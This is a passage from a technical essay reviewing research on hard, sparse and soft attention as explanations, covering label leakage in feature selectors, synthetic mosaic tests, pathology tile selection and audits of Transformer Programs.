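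The radiologists' preference was very consistent, and they ranked L2X last, which shows that an expert may notice when a selection makes no medical sense. But they judged whether the regions would be enough for a doctor, which is a test of plausibility. The methods could also select different numbers of regions, so a method may have ranked higher partly because it showed more of the heart.

EVAL-X can miss codes that use informative items. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a test on film reviews in which researchers explained a model's predictions by picking words typical of the predicted label. They used nothing else about the model, yet ten words were enough for an EVAL-X accuracy of 83.7%. A kitchen selector could do the same by picking a safely sheathed knife whenever it found a different hazard. Knives are associated with unsafe kitchens, so the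 second predictor would often predict "unsafe" too.

EVAL-X also does badly with control-flow features when the selector has only one pick. In the four-patch experiment, where higher scores are better, it gave the misleading selection −0.41 and a rule that always picked the bottom-right patch −0.61. The fixed rule scored lower even though a choice that never changes can't carry information about the label. STRIPE-X, a stricter score proposed by Puli and colleagues, subtracts a penalty for any such information in the choice itself. It reversed the order, giving the misleading selection −0.87 and the fixed rule −0.61. But STRIPE-X needs another trained model to estimate the penalty, and errors in that estimate can lower the score of a selection that doesn't encode the label.

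### Why a useful single choice leaks

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. Label leakage occurs when learning that the selector chose an item changes the probability of the label beyond what the item's content already implies. Feature leakage occurs when learning this changes the probabilities of what the unselected items contain. Puli and colleagues define encoding using essentially the same comparison as label leakage.

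Suppose the same kind of knife appears in 100 kitchens, 50 of them unsafe, and the selector picks it in 40 kitchens, 38 of them unsafe. Based on the knife alone, the chance that the kitchen is unsafe is 50%. Knowing that the selector picked it raises the chance to 95%. The extra information comes from the rest of the kitchen, which the selector used to make its choice. An auditor with enough labelled images could calculate these two percentages for common objects.

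Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector has no leakage only if the probability of each selection depends on nothing but the selected items. This has a striking consequence for one-hot attention. Let pᵢ(vᵢ) be the probability of picking object i, which may depend only on that object's own vector. The selector always picks one object, so for every scene:

p₁(v₁) + p₂(v₂) + … + pₙ(vₙ) = 1

If we replace the knife with a sheathed one, the other objects haven't changed, so their probabilities can't change. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so the knife's can't change either. The same argument works for every object, so the selector must choose without regard to what any of them looks like. The researchers call this "blind" selection. The proof assumes that any objects can appear together, which is only roughly true of real kitchens.

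Practically any one-hot selector that responds to the scene leaks some information about the objects it didn't pick. Much of this is harmless. A selector that always picks the sharpest object reveals that the others are less sharp, and few people would call that cheating. The leak matters to the extent that the model's accuracy depends on it.

One dangerous object can be enough to make a kitchen unsafe, so if the model answers "unsafe" and selects a knife, a person can at least inspect the knife. A kitchen is safe, however, only if nothing in it is dangerous, and no single object can show that. If the selector picks the most dangerous object and the predictor receives a banana, "safe" is a sensible answer, because the selector would have picked a loose knife over the banana. But a person given the banana as an explanation has to trust that the selector checked everything else.

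Oosterhuis and colleagues tested whether existing methods leak. They used a toy problem with ten yes-or-no features and calculated the lowest error possible without leakage for each number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all had errors below this limit, which proves that they leaked.

Their own method, SUWR, avoids leakage by revealing features in steps. It chooses the first feature without looking at the input, and each later choice depends only on what it has already revealed. On synthetic data like the data described above, it always selected the control-flow number and found at least 97% of the relevant features. On small pictures of clothing, it was more accurate than REAL-X when both used the same number of patches. It correctly classified one picture of a bag from three patches on the bag's edges and an empty patch above it.

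The drawback is that SUWR makes its choices one at a time and must run the selector again for each. With only one pick, it would have to choose without seeing any of the objects, so if they came in random order, it would pick one at random.

### Replacing the blanks with random values

A blank gives the predictor information, because it shows that the selector left something out. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) give the example of a café whose profit depends on different drinks in warm and cold weather. The selector can blank out the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a blank means "warm". The authors prove that this trick lets the model leave out a "switch" feature like temperature at least as often as its most common state occurs, without losing accuracy. If the feature has two equally common states, the model can leave it out at least half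 the time.

Their method, Hide&Seek, fills the gaps with random values taken from other examples, so that the predictor can't easily tell what is missing. They tested it on synthetic data of the same kind, with these median results:

| Method | Switch feature found | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 100% | 5 seconds |
| REAL-X | 100% | 1 minute 16 seconds |
| L2X | about 58% | 3 seconds |
| INVASE | about 51% | 1 hour 19 minutes |

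INVASE's result is almost exactly the 50% that the theory allows. Hide&Seek still found the switch feature more than 99% of the time when the features were highly correlated. It did less well with real credit-card records and artificial labels. In the three tasks with a switch, 28–39% of the features it selected were irrelevant.

Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X as free of leakage, which conflicts with the results of both Oosterhuis and colleagues and Puli and colleagues. This is probably because Ellinson and colleagues only test whether the method selects the switch feature. REAL-X passes this test when there is no limit on how many features it can select, but a method can pass and still leak in other ways.

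The guarantee for Hide&Seek also applies to an idealised version, with weights of exactly 0 or 1 and random values that fit the selected features. The actual method draws each value independently and uses weights between 0 and 1, counting a feature as selected if its weight is above 0.5. A feature with a weight of 0.4 counts as unselected, although 40% of its value reaches the predictor. This is soft selection, so the exact guarantee of a one-hot choice does not apply.

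Even the idealised version seems to have a gap, because the proof treats the selected set as fixed, while a real selector chooses it after examining the input. Suppose every kitchen has two mugs, each equally likely to be red or blue whatever the label. Where possible, the selector keeps a red mug if the kitchen is unsafe and a blue one if it is safe, and the method gives the other mug a random colour. The predictor will then receive two red mugs in 3/8 of unsafe kitchens but only 1/8 of safe ones. The colours now help predict the label, although they were unrelated to it in the original photographs.

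Applying the method to one-hot attention over objects would also change the design, because the predictor would receive the chosen object along with random objects from other kitchens, with no label showing which was real. A knife from another kitchen could then cause the predictor to classify a safe kitchen as unsafe.

### From pixels to objects

The experiments above used pixels, patches, words and lists of numbers. Until someone runs the same tests on a one-hot selector over slots, we can only infer how far their results extend to object vectors.

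The pixel code worked because the predictor could tell where the chosen pixel was. In the basic object design, the predictor receives the chosen vector but not its number in the list, so a code that picks object 7 to signal class 7 fails. But the classifiers in OCEAN receive slot numbers, and the controller in Pinto and Tavares's agent receives only a location.

If the predictor receives the chosen object's number in the list, the model has to shuffle the list after the selector chooses, so that the number is random. If it shuffles first and gives the same order to the selector and the predictor, the selector can still signal class 7 by picking whatever object is now in seventh place. It is simpler not to give the predictor the number at all.

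Neither measure stops a code based on what the objects look like. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with pictures of boats and islands, all of which contain both sea and sky. If the selector shows the sea for every boat and the sky for every island, the predictor can classify every picture correctly, even though sea and sky are equally common in both classes.

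In the same way, a kitchen selector could pick something red for "unsafe" and something blue for "safe". If each object is red or blue at random, the code fails only when every object has the wrong colour. With three objects, that happens in 1 of 8 kitchens, so the model would be right 87.5% of the time. With ten, it would be right 99.9% of the time. Size, shape or position in the photograph would work just as well, since slot vectors usually describe all of them. A longer list of objects therefore makes it easier for the selector to encode the answer, even if the predictor never receives an object's number.

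Wäldchen and colleagues propose training the predictor against a second selector, which picks features that lead the predictor to the wrong answer. If the predictor has learned that sea means "boat", the second selector can pick the sea from a picture of an island. The predictor is allowed to answer "don't know", and it soon learns not to rely on the sea or the sky. The first selector then has to find features that belong to one class only. The researchers calculate a minimum for how informative the selected features are from how often the predictor is right with the first selector and how often it is wrong with the second.

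The defence can fail when features are spread thinly over one class and concentrated in a few images of the other. In their example, one class has six pictures that each show a different fish and one picture of six pieces of fruit. The other class has six pictures that each show one of those pieces of fruit and one picture of all six fish. Each fish and each piece of fruit appears once in each class, so none is informative on its own. Yet using any fish to indicate the first class and any fruit to indicate the second works on 12 of the 14 pictures, and the second selector can exploit only the other two. The researchers prove that the size of this problem can't exceed the number of features in an image. This limit favours choosing among ten objects over choosing among thousands of possible image regions. But their experiments used small datasets, and the theory covers only two classes. *Neural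 Concept Verifier* (2025) extends the approach to concepts instead of raw features.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020), a thesis mostly about text, describes a check that takes less work, which is to run the whole model again on the selected features alone and see whether the answer stays the same. One hypothetical model selects only "very" from a review containing "very good" and gives the review the top score. Given "very" alone, it selects nothing and returns a neutral score, which shows that the first score also depended on "good". This check is nearly useless for a one-hot selector. If the knife is the only object left, the selector has to pick it, the predictor receives the same vector as before, and the label can't change.

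Holding the pick fixed and editing the chosen object would be more informative. If sheathing the knife leaves the label at "unsafe", the predictor probably wasn't responding to the danger of the blade. If painting the handle blue changes the label to "safe", the predictor was using colour. Neither edit would reveal the influence of the hob's indicator light, because in that case the predictor does use the object it receives. To find that influence, an auditor would have to edit the unchosen objects one at a time, let the selector choose again after each edit, and record which edits change its choice.

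## Tests of whether sharper attention points at the right evidence

A record can accurately list what the predictor received even when those inputs are poor evidence for the answer. To test for this, researchers need to know which part of an input should determine the answer, but for most photographs this is unknown. In the kitchen example, people might reasonably disagree about whether the knife or the cloth makes the scene unsafe. One solution is to build images in which only one part can determine the answer.

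### A task with one right place to look

In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) built mosaics of nine segments. One segment, the foreground, determines the label. The other eight are background, chosen without regard to the label, so they contain no information about it. The foreground can be in any position, and the training data includes the label but not the position.

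In the image version, each segment is a small photograph from CIFAR-10. The foreground segment shows a car, a plane or a bird, and the model has to classify it. The background segments come from the other seven categories, such as cats and ships.

The model scores each segment xⱼ separately with a selector, turns the scores into weights αⱼ with softmax and blends the segments. A predictor g then names the class from the blend:

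label = g(α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α₉x₉)

Correct focus is the share of mosaics in which the foreground gets the highest score. Random scoring would give 11.1%, or one mosaic in nine.

Pandey and colleagues call the task "cartoon-like", and real scenes are more complicated. The cloth in the kitchen matters only because the kettle is hot, so no single part determines the label. The advantage of the mosaics is that we can tell for certain when a model focuses on the wrong part.

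### Right answers from the wrong place

Pandey and colleagues first trained small models on simplified mosaics, in which each segment is a point on a plane. They found three ways for a model to reach 100% accuracy with a correct focus of only about 70%.

In the first case, the selector mistakes one foreground class for background. Suppose it gives cars and planes high scores but birds a low one. The blend for a bird mosaic is then mostly background, and the predictor learns to label such blends "bird". A better selector was simple enough for the model to learn, but training didn't find it.

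In the second case, the selector is too simple to separate the foreground from the background at all. The predictor compensates by learning to interpret the badly weighted blends, so the full model is accurate even though both of its parts are wrong.

In the third, the predictor is so capable that training does not push the selector to improve. Suppose every background segment is the number 0, and the foreground is 9 for one class and −9 for the other. With equal weights, the blend is 1 or −1, and the predictor can learn to tell the classes apart from that before the selector has learned anything useful.

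Something similar may happen with real photographs. *Toward an Optimal Configuration for Tree Species Classification from Bark Images* (2026) describes a classifier that uses soft attention over patches of tree trunk. Most patches got nearly equal weights, and the few with higher weights formed no pattern that a person could connect to bark features. Larger patches made the weights even more uniform. But bark looks much the same all over a trunk, so there may be no single region that the classifier should attend to.

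One-hot weights would prevent the third failure, because the predictor would never receive a blend, but they would not prevent the first. A one-hot selector could pick the foreground for cars and planes and a background segment for birds. With this form of encoding, the predictor would always be right to answer "bird" when it received a background segment.

### Sharper weights on the image mosaics

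Pandey and colleagues then compared five kinds of attention on the CIFAR-10 mosaics: softmax, sparsemax, softmax with a training penalty on spread-out weights, spherical softmax, and hard attention. Spherical softmax divides the square of each score by the sum of the squares. In training, their hard attention runs the predictor on all nine segments and weights each error by αⱼ, instead of using Gumbel-Softmax. After training, it passes on only the top-scoring segment.

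They also tested blending in two places. The first three columns below are for models that blend the raw pixels, and the last two are for models that blend features from the selector's sixth layer. The figures are averages, over three runs in most cases.

| | Accuracy (pixels) | Correct focus (pixels) | Weights above 0.01 (pixels) | Accuracy (features) | Correct focus (features) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
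| Softmax | 95.0% | 79.8% | 4.2 | 95.1% | 86.2% |
| Softmax with penalty | 94.8% | 80.0% | 3.5 | 95.4% | 83.6% |
| Sparsemax | 95.8% | 91.4% | 1.9 | 94.2% | 85.5% |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2% | 91.1% | 2.6 | 95.1% | 91.3% |
| Hard attention | 92.1% | 87.6% | 1.3 | 74.5% | 86.5% |

With raw pixels, the softmax model was right 95.0% of the time but focused correctly only 79.8% of the time. Subtracting the second figure from the first shows that in at least 15% of the mosaics, it gave the right answer while its heat map was brightest in the wrong place. The same subtraction gives at least 4% for sparsemax and hard attention.

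Other results in the table show that sharpness alone doesn't explain the better focus. The penalty made the weights sharper without improving the focus. Spherical softmax improved the focus by 11 points, although its weights were about as spread out as those of ordinary softmax on entropy, a standard measure of spread (1.06 against 1.03). Hard attention had by far the sharpest weights but came third on focus. When the models blended features instead of pixels, sparsemax lost its advantage over softmax, and hard attention lost 18 points of accuracy.

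### A result that doesn't add up

On a synthetic version of the task, hard attention seems to fail to focus on the right evidence, even though its accuracy was 97.3%. Its correct focus was 12.1%, close to the 11.1% expected from random scoring. Softmax had an accuracy of 98.9% and a correct focus of 77.8%, and sparsemax had 98.6% and 77.1%. Pandey and colleagues conclude that hard attention isn't a good candidate for most practical applications.

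The two figures for hard attention are incompatible with the model as the paper describes it. The predictor receives only the top-scoring segment. If that is a background segment, its content is the same whichever of the three equally likely labels is correct, and the predictor's answer can match only one of them. Right answers based on background segments can therefore make up at most a third of all mosaics:

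accuracy ≤ correct focus + 1/3 = 12.1% + 33.3% = 45.4%

To reach 97.3% accuracy, the model would have to focus on the correct segment at least 64% of the time. The evaluation may have compared the picks with the wrong positions, which would explain why the measured focus is so close to chance, or it may have measured accuracy on something other than the single top segment. The paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy. Until someone reruns the experiment, this result is poor evidence against hard attention.

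The same arithmetic shows an advantage of the one-hot design. To be accurate on this task, a one-hot model must find the foreground fairly often, while a soft model may not need to find it at all.

### Why soft and hard attention fail differently

*On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks* (2023) uses the same task to track the weight on the foreground during training. With soft attention, many mosaics end up with a middling weight on the foreground. The predictor can reduce its error almost to zero without a weight of 1, so there is little error left to train the selector to raise the weight further.

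With hard attention, the weight on the foreground usually ends up below 0.2 or above 0.8. When the weight is small, a slight increase barely reduces the training error, so a selector that starts badly may not improve. A third training method treats the foreground's position as an unknown and maximises the overall probability of the right label. It gave the selector a strong training signal even from a bad start and had the best results of the three.

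Pandey and colleagues noticed that when a soft model was accurate but focused on the wrong segment, its weights were usually spread out, so a diffuse heat map can serve as a warning in an audit. Hard attention's one-hot record looks equally certain whether the selection is good or bad, so logging the selector's scores along with its choice would help auditors.

### Attention and object boxes in captioning

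Pandey and colleagues also tested a soft-attention captioning model, of the kind introduced by Xu and colleagues, on ordinary photographs. The photographs came from COCO, a dataset in which people drew boxes around objects of 80 types. Whenever the model wrote a word for one of these objects, such as "dog", the researchers compared its attention map for that word with the object's box. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the map is even inside the box and zero outside it, and 0 if the two don't overlap.

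The average cosine was 0.54. Maps that marked 20 of the 196 cells at random averaged 0.24, and maps that marked the model's 20 highest-weighted cells averaged 0.43. The model was trained without any boxes, so Pandey and colleagues take this as evidence that attention aligns with the relevant object.

The comparison between 0.43 and 0.24 supports them, because both kinds of map mark 20 cells. The comparison between 0.54 and 0.24 is much weaker evidence, because this measure favours maps that cover more of the image. In the paper's example of bad attention, an object fills the top-left quarter of a picture, and a two-by-two map gives the top two cells 0.3 each and the bottom two 0.2 each. That map's cosine similarity to the object's true location is 0.59, while picking one of the four cells at random scores 0.25 on average.

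An even map would be a better baseline. If each cell becomes a square of pixels, an even map scores √(196/20), or 3.1, times as much as a random 20-cell map. That would be about 0.75, well above the trained model's 0.54. Smoothing the maps while enlarging them would narrow the gap. Pandey and colleagues don't report this baseline, so the 0.54 doesn't show that the model's full map is better than no attention, and the drop from 0.54 to 0.43 doesn't show that sharpening the map made it worse.

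### Sharp weights on mixed vectors

Even a perfectly sharp weight may not identify a single part of the input. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem in text models where, as in Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM, each word's vector also contains information about other words. If sparse attention gives zero weight to the vector for "not" in "not good", the word can still influence the answer through the vector for "good".

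They tested two types of network, a BiLSTM and a small transformer, on two sets of film reviews (IMDb and SST) and one set of newsgroup posts (20News). First, they used gradients to measure how strongly each word influenced each internal vector. They scored the spread of influence from 0, where a single word has all the influence, to 1, where all words have equal influence. The averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.93 with softmax and from 0.46 to 0.91 with sparsemax, so the vectors mixed information from multiple words under both kinds of attention.

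They then measured how well the attention weights matched importance, again using gradients. The table gives the average rank correlation.

| | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Internal vectors, softmax | Internal vectors, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, 20News | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
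| Transformer, 20News | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Meister and colleagues found that sparse attention was usually a better guide to which internal vectors mattered, but not to which words mattered. The correlation between attention and word importance fell in four of the six cases. When they measured importance by deleting words instead, the correlation fell in three cases and rose in three.

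They conclude that nobody should assume, without concrete evidence, that sparse attention makes a model more interpretable, and that it may even make it less interpretable. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain, partly because they report one result inconsistently. They say that influence on the prediction spread over more words as attention became sparser. But the correlations they report between sparsity and this spread are negative, from −0.41 to −0.94, which would mean that influence became more concentrated, so either the signs or the description must be wrong.

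The study also has no record of which words should have mattered. It tests whether attention matches the words the model used, while the mosaics test whether the model used the right evidence.

### Models that avoid the mixing problem

The objection about mixed vectors applies to selectors that choose among slots or among patch vectors from a vision transformer. It doesn't apply to models that select raw inputs before any mixing, such as the mosaic models that use raw pixels and Saccader's classifier, which processes each window separately.

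A vision transformer can avoid the problem if it selects regions early enough. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) describes iFAM, which uses one transformer to choose regions and another to solve the task. The first receives the whole image, while the second blocks all attention to and from the unselected patches in every layer, so nothing from them can enter the selected vectors. The paper contrasts this with late masking, where the model extracts features from the whole image and discards some of them only after information from different patches has mixed. Even with early masking, the first transformer could still pass information to the second through its choice of regions.

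### Hard attention on real photographs

Saccader was an early test of whether hard attention over patches could work on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Elsayed and colleagues report 75.03% accuracy for their best version, which picks six patches covering 29% of the image. This version uses Saccader only to choose the patches, and a more powerful network classifies them at higher resolution. The basic version reached about 70% with six patches.

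"Saccader: Improving Accuracy of Hard Attention Models for Vision" uses an occlusion test to check whether the patches Saccader picks are relevant. The test blacks out those patches and measures how much accuracy falls in a separate network, a standard ResNet. Accuracy fell more than when the blacked-out patches were chosen at random, by edge detection or by an older hard-attention model.

Because a separate network did the classifying, this test shows that the patches contain information that another classifier also needs. That makes it unlikely that Saccader was relying on a private code. Saccader's training also makes a code less likely, since its classifier learned from all 361 windows before the selector began to choose. The test doesn't show what Saccader itself used, but the design already guarantees that. Nor does a large drop in accuracy show that the patches contain the evidence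 a person would want. If boats usually appear on water, blacking out the water might also reduce accuracy.

Malinowski, Doersch and colleagues used a much simpler selector in *Learning Visual Question Answering by Bootstrapping Hard Attention* (2018). Their model divides a photograph into 100 cells, combines each cell's vector with the question and keeps the longest of the resulting vectors. They tested it on VQA-CP, a dataset whose answers are hard to guess from the question alone.

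| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hard attention, 16 cells | 26.99% |
| Hard attention, 32 cells | 27.43% |
| Hard attention, 48 cells | 27.94% |
| All 100 cells, equal weights | 27.96% |
| Soft attention | 26.60% |
| Soft attention with position information | 27.77% |

The model could drop more than half of the cells with almost no loss of accuracy, and soft attention did no better than weighting all cells equally. Malinowski and colleagues also tried straight-through training on CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated shapes, but it was either less accurate than their method or very unstable.

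The only evidence that the model kept the right cells is a set of example pictures. In most of them, the kept cells cover the relevant object and some background. In one, the authors suspect that the model gave the right answer for the wrong reason. Each cell's vector draws on a wide area of the image, so the mixing problem applies here too.

The selection rule may not work in newer networks either. It relies on long vectors marking important content, but Darcet and colleagues found that the longest vectors in large vision transformers mostly belong to plain background. A selector that kept the longest vectors might pick the blank parts of the worktop.

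### When the rest of the model does the work

Papadopoulos, Korus and Memon (2021), in *Hard-Attention for Scalable Image Classification*, describe a model called TNet that first examines a shrunken copy of the whole image. It then picks a few regions to examine in more detail and averages everything it has found. On ImageNet, it did better than the basic Saccader with fewer regions:

| Regions picked | With the whole-image view | Regions only |
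|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.29% | – |
| 1 | 73.12% | – |
| 2 | 74.12% | 67.95% |
| 3 | 74.41% | 69.66% |
| 5 | 74.62% | 71.05% |

The shrunken copy alone gives an accuracy of 67.29%, and the first region adds less than six points. A record listing only that region would leave out the source of most of the model's accuracy. The last column shows that the regions are informative by themselves, but its results come from a restricted version of the model, not the one that made the original predictions.

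TNet also shows how a selector can point at the right place without responding to the image. On a set of satellite photographs, it mostly picked regions near the centre, whatever the image contained. Almost all the objects of interest were in the centre, so the picks were nearly always relevant. The selector would have scored well on an occlusion test or a comparison with object boxes. Moving the objects away from the centre would be a better test.

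Better classifiers may make this problem worse. *EVA* (2026), a paper on a newer hard-attention model, warns that a stronger feature extractor can raise accuracy while reducing the need to choose informative places. The selector may then follow the same routine for every image. If the model can classify a kitchen from one glance, training does little to teach the selector to find the knife.

Soft attention can also rank regions usefully. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) reveals ImageNet photographs piece by piece, starting where a vision transformer's attention is strongest. Less than half of the pixels recovered most of the original accuracy, but full accuracy required almost the whole image. A soft map can therefore guide a hard selection, even when its individual weights don't reliably show what determined an answer.

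### Selecting tiles from pathology slides

Pathology offers a practical test, because a digital slide can contain thousands of tiles and a doctor can't inspect them all closely. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* examines how few tiles an existing classifier needs. A selector learns to rank the tiles so that the top ones support the right diagnosis and the rest don't. The classifier stays fixed, so it can't learn a code from the selector.

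To test a ranking, the researchers reveal the tiles in order until the classifier gives the right diagnosis with at least 90% confidence. These are the results for a transformer classifier that distinguishes two types of lung cancer. The tile counts include only slides that reached 90%.

| Ranking | Average tiles needed | Slides that reached 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate ranking from the classifier itself | 7.33 | 91.7% |
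| Selector trained with a soft gate | 8.03 | 87.1% |
| Selector trained with a hard gate | 3.21 | 90.1% |

The soft gate applies a binary Gumbel-Softmax to each tile, while the hard gate keeps exactly 32 tiles and uses straight-through training. The soft gate did worse than using no trained selector. The researchers attribute this to a relaxation gap, because the soft gate is trained with partial weights but tested on whole tiles. This is good evidence for hard selection when people will see a short list. But the comparison covers only one classifier and one dataset, and the two gates also differ in their noise and in how they limit the number of tiles.

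Even if a small set of tiles is sufficient, the selector may not have found special evidence. The researchers also measured how well the classifier could tell the diagnoses apart using only 32 tiles, on a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| | Full slide | 32 random tiles | 32 selected tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 0.974 | 0.969 | 0.954 |
| Breast | 0.907 | 0.881 | 0.885 |
| Prostate | 0.989 | 0.931 | 0.945 |

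On the lung slides, random tiles did slightly better than selected ones. Tumour tissue often covers much of a slide, so many different sets of tiles can support the same diagnosis. Consistent with this, removing the selector's top 256 tiles from these slides lowered the average probability of the right diagnosis by only 0.046.

The selected tiles can therefore be enough for a diagnosis without being necessary for it. If a kitchen had five loose knives, any one of them would be a good reason for the label "unsafe", but removing that knife wouldn't change the label. An auditor who relied only on a deletion test might wrongly reject a record that listed just one knife.

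Hard selection did not always give the best ranking either. A simpler classifier with ordinary soft attention needed an average of only 1.10 tiles on the breast slides when the researchers ranked tiles by its own attention weights. Adding the trained selector increased this to 3.21. A classifier that uses hard selection in training needed 1.36 tiles on the lung slides but 15.83 on the breast slides.

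None of these tests compares the tiles with tumour regions marked by pathologists. In informal feedback, pathologists said they don't examine slides by reviewing isolated tiles, so the researchers show the selected tiles in their original positions on the whole slide.

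## Checking whole models whose attention is discrete or sparse

In most of the models above, only one step is discrete. The record shows which tiles or objects the selector passed to the classifier, but the classifier is still an ordinary network, and nobody can see directly how it gets from a knife to the label "unsafe". Some researchers have therefore made every attention step discrete, which should let an expert follow the whole computation. Almost all of this work uses text or strings of symbols.

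### How a Transformer Program works

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, designed a small transformer, called a Transformer Program, that a script can convert into Python code after training. It keeps information in separate categorical variables, such as the symbol at a position or the position's number, whereas an ordinary transformer keeps everything it has computed about a word in one long vector. Each variable takes one value from a fixed list.

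Each attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A rule pairs every query value with exactly one key value. The head attends to the nearest position that fits the rule, or to the start of the sequence if none fits, and copies the value from there into a new variable. Because the head copies only that value and the code shows where it came from, information from different positions can't mix unnoticed.

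One simple task uses alternating letters and numbers. Given "a1b2b2a", the model should output the number that followed the earlier "a", which is 1. The trained program does this with two heads. The first copies the symbol from the previous position:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| Copied symbol | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

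At position 7, the second head attends to the position whose copied symbol is "a". This is position 2, so the head copies the symbol there, which is 1.

During training, Gumbel-Softmax smooths the choices of variable, rule and position as its temperature falls from 3.0 to 0.01. The researchers then keep the most probable option for each choice, and a script writes each attention head as a Python function. Small look-up tables combine pairs of variables.

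Two parts of the program are not one-hot. Counting heads add up values from every position that fits their rule, and the final classifier uses decimal weights to add up the evidence for each possible answer.

The programs got more than 99% of the output symbols right on five of seven tasks with short strings, such as sorting or reversing them. On real text, a program had an F1 of 76.1 at finding names in news reports, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer. Programs were also about as accurate as standard transformers at classifying sentences on three of four datasets. But a simple method that ignores word order came within 1.2 points of the program on those three, so the tasks hardly needed attention.

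### A perfect score and a wrong answer

*What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) audits programs of this kind on nine tasks, starting from 2,160 trained models. In one task, the program labels each symbol in a sequence with the number of times it occurs, so 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. The sequences contain one to seven symbols, drawn from a set of six. The best program labeled every sequence in its test sample correctly.

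Lee and colleagues then translated the program into logical constraints and had a solver search for inputs that would produce a wrong answer. They counted a failure only if running the Python code also gave the wrong answer. The search found a failure on an input made up of seven copies of the symbol 4. The program should have labeled every position seven, but it returned six.

Reading the code explained the error. The counting head correctly output seven. But the classifier takes its list of possible answers from the training data, which contained no counts of seven, so the list stopped at six. Seven is the correct answer for only 6 of the 335,922 possible inputs, so a random test of a few thousand sequences would usually include none of them.

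The researchers added sequences with high counts to the training data and retrained five models from different starting points. All five answered correctly on all 335,922 possible sequences of up to seven symbols. This is the strongest possible evidence for those lengths, but the check didn't cover longer sequences. It also tested only the discrete neural networks, not the Python code extracted from them.

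It is less clear how much discrete attention helped. Anyone could run an ordinary network on 335,922 short inputs, or notice that its list of answers stops at six. Reading the code also showed that the count itself was correct, which narrowed the search for the fault.

A second model with the same design failed on 42 inputs: the six that require a seven, and 36 in which one symbol appears six times. Six was on its list of answers, so a missing label doesn't explain those 36 errors. The audit doesn't identify their cause.

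Similar changes worked less well for sorting. At first, extra examples with many repeated symbols raised the average number of failures from 11 to 48 out of 19,530 inputs. After about 30 retraining runs with different mixtures of examples, one model passed every input.

### Readable code that nobody fully understands

Another task is to list the symbols in a sequence from most to least frequent. For 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, but the program returned 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced how the classifier scored the options for second place:

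| | Answer 3 (correct) | Answer 4 (returned) |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution from the count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| All other contributions | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

The program had counted the 4s correctly. The mistake came from the classifier, which multiplied that count by its decimal weights and lowered the right answer's score far more than the wrong one's. So even with discrete attention, the explanation ends in a weighted sum of many contributions, as it does with soft attention.

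A larger model, trained on more data with more ties, returned 4, 1, 1 for the same input, and again a correct count contributed to the wrong answer.

The two ranking programs have 2,145 and 2,022 lines of Python, and each contains 96 attention heads and look-up tables. Lee and colleagues explained particular errors but did not work out either program's full method. An expert can therefore trace every step of one decision without knowing what the program will do with the next input.

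### How much accuracy discrete models lose

Earlier studies of Transformer Programs scored each output symbol separately. Lee and colleagues also measured how often the whole answer was right, and this score was much lower on some tasks. The table shows the best models they found, not averages.

| Task | Symbols right | Whole answers right | Whole answers right, best after changes | Error found in final model? |
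|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting symbols | 100% | 100% | 100% | No |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% | 100% | No |
| Reversing | 99.96% | 99.79% | 99.79% | Yes |
| Matching brackets, one type | 99.89% | 98.60% | 98.60% | Yes |
| Matching brackets, two types | 99.35% | 95.75% | 96.50% | Yes |
| Counting equally common symbols | 98.41% | 97.45% | 100% | No |
| Ranking by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% | 57.60% | Yes |
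| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% | 76.30% | Yes |
| Addition with position hints | 91.52% | 39.66% | 84.22% | Yes |

The 57.60% for ranking comes from the soft version of the model and from a test set with more ties, so it doesn't show how much the discrete program improved.

Addition also produced an extreme relaxation gap. Partway through training, one soft model got 90.50% of whole answers right, but the Python program extracted from it at that point got only 14.16% right. The program was scored slightly more leniently, so the difference in scoring can't explain the drop. Anyone who read the program to understand the soft model would have been studying something that behaved very differently.

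Training for longer didn't solve the problem, and the same run ended at 56.12%. On the task of counting equally common symbols, five soft models all reached at least 99.89% accuracy. As the temperature fell, four of them dropped to 32%, 77%, 92% and 97%, while the other stayed at 100%.

### Removing most of a language model's attention links

Sparse attention requires less drastic changes, and researchers can apply it to a model that already exists. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave every possible attention link between two words a gate that is either open or closed. With query qᵢ, key kⱼ, value vⱼ and ordinary softmax weight αᵢⱼ, the formulas are:

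gate: Aᵢⱼ = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), otherwise 0

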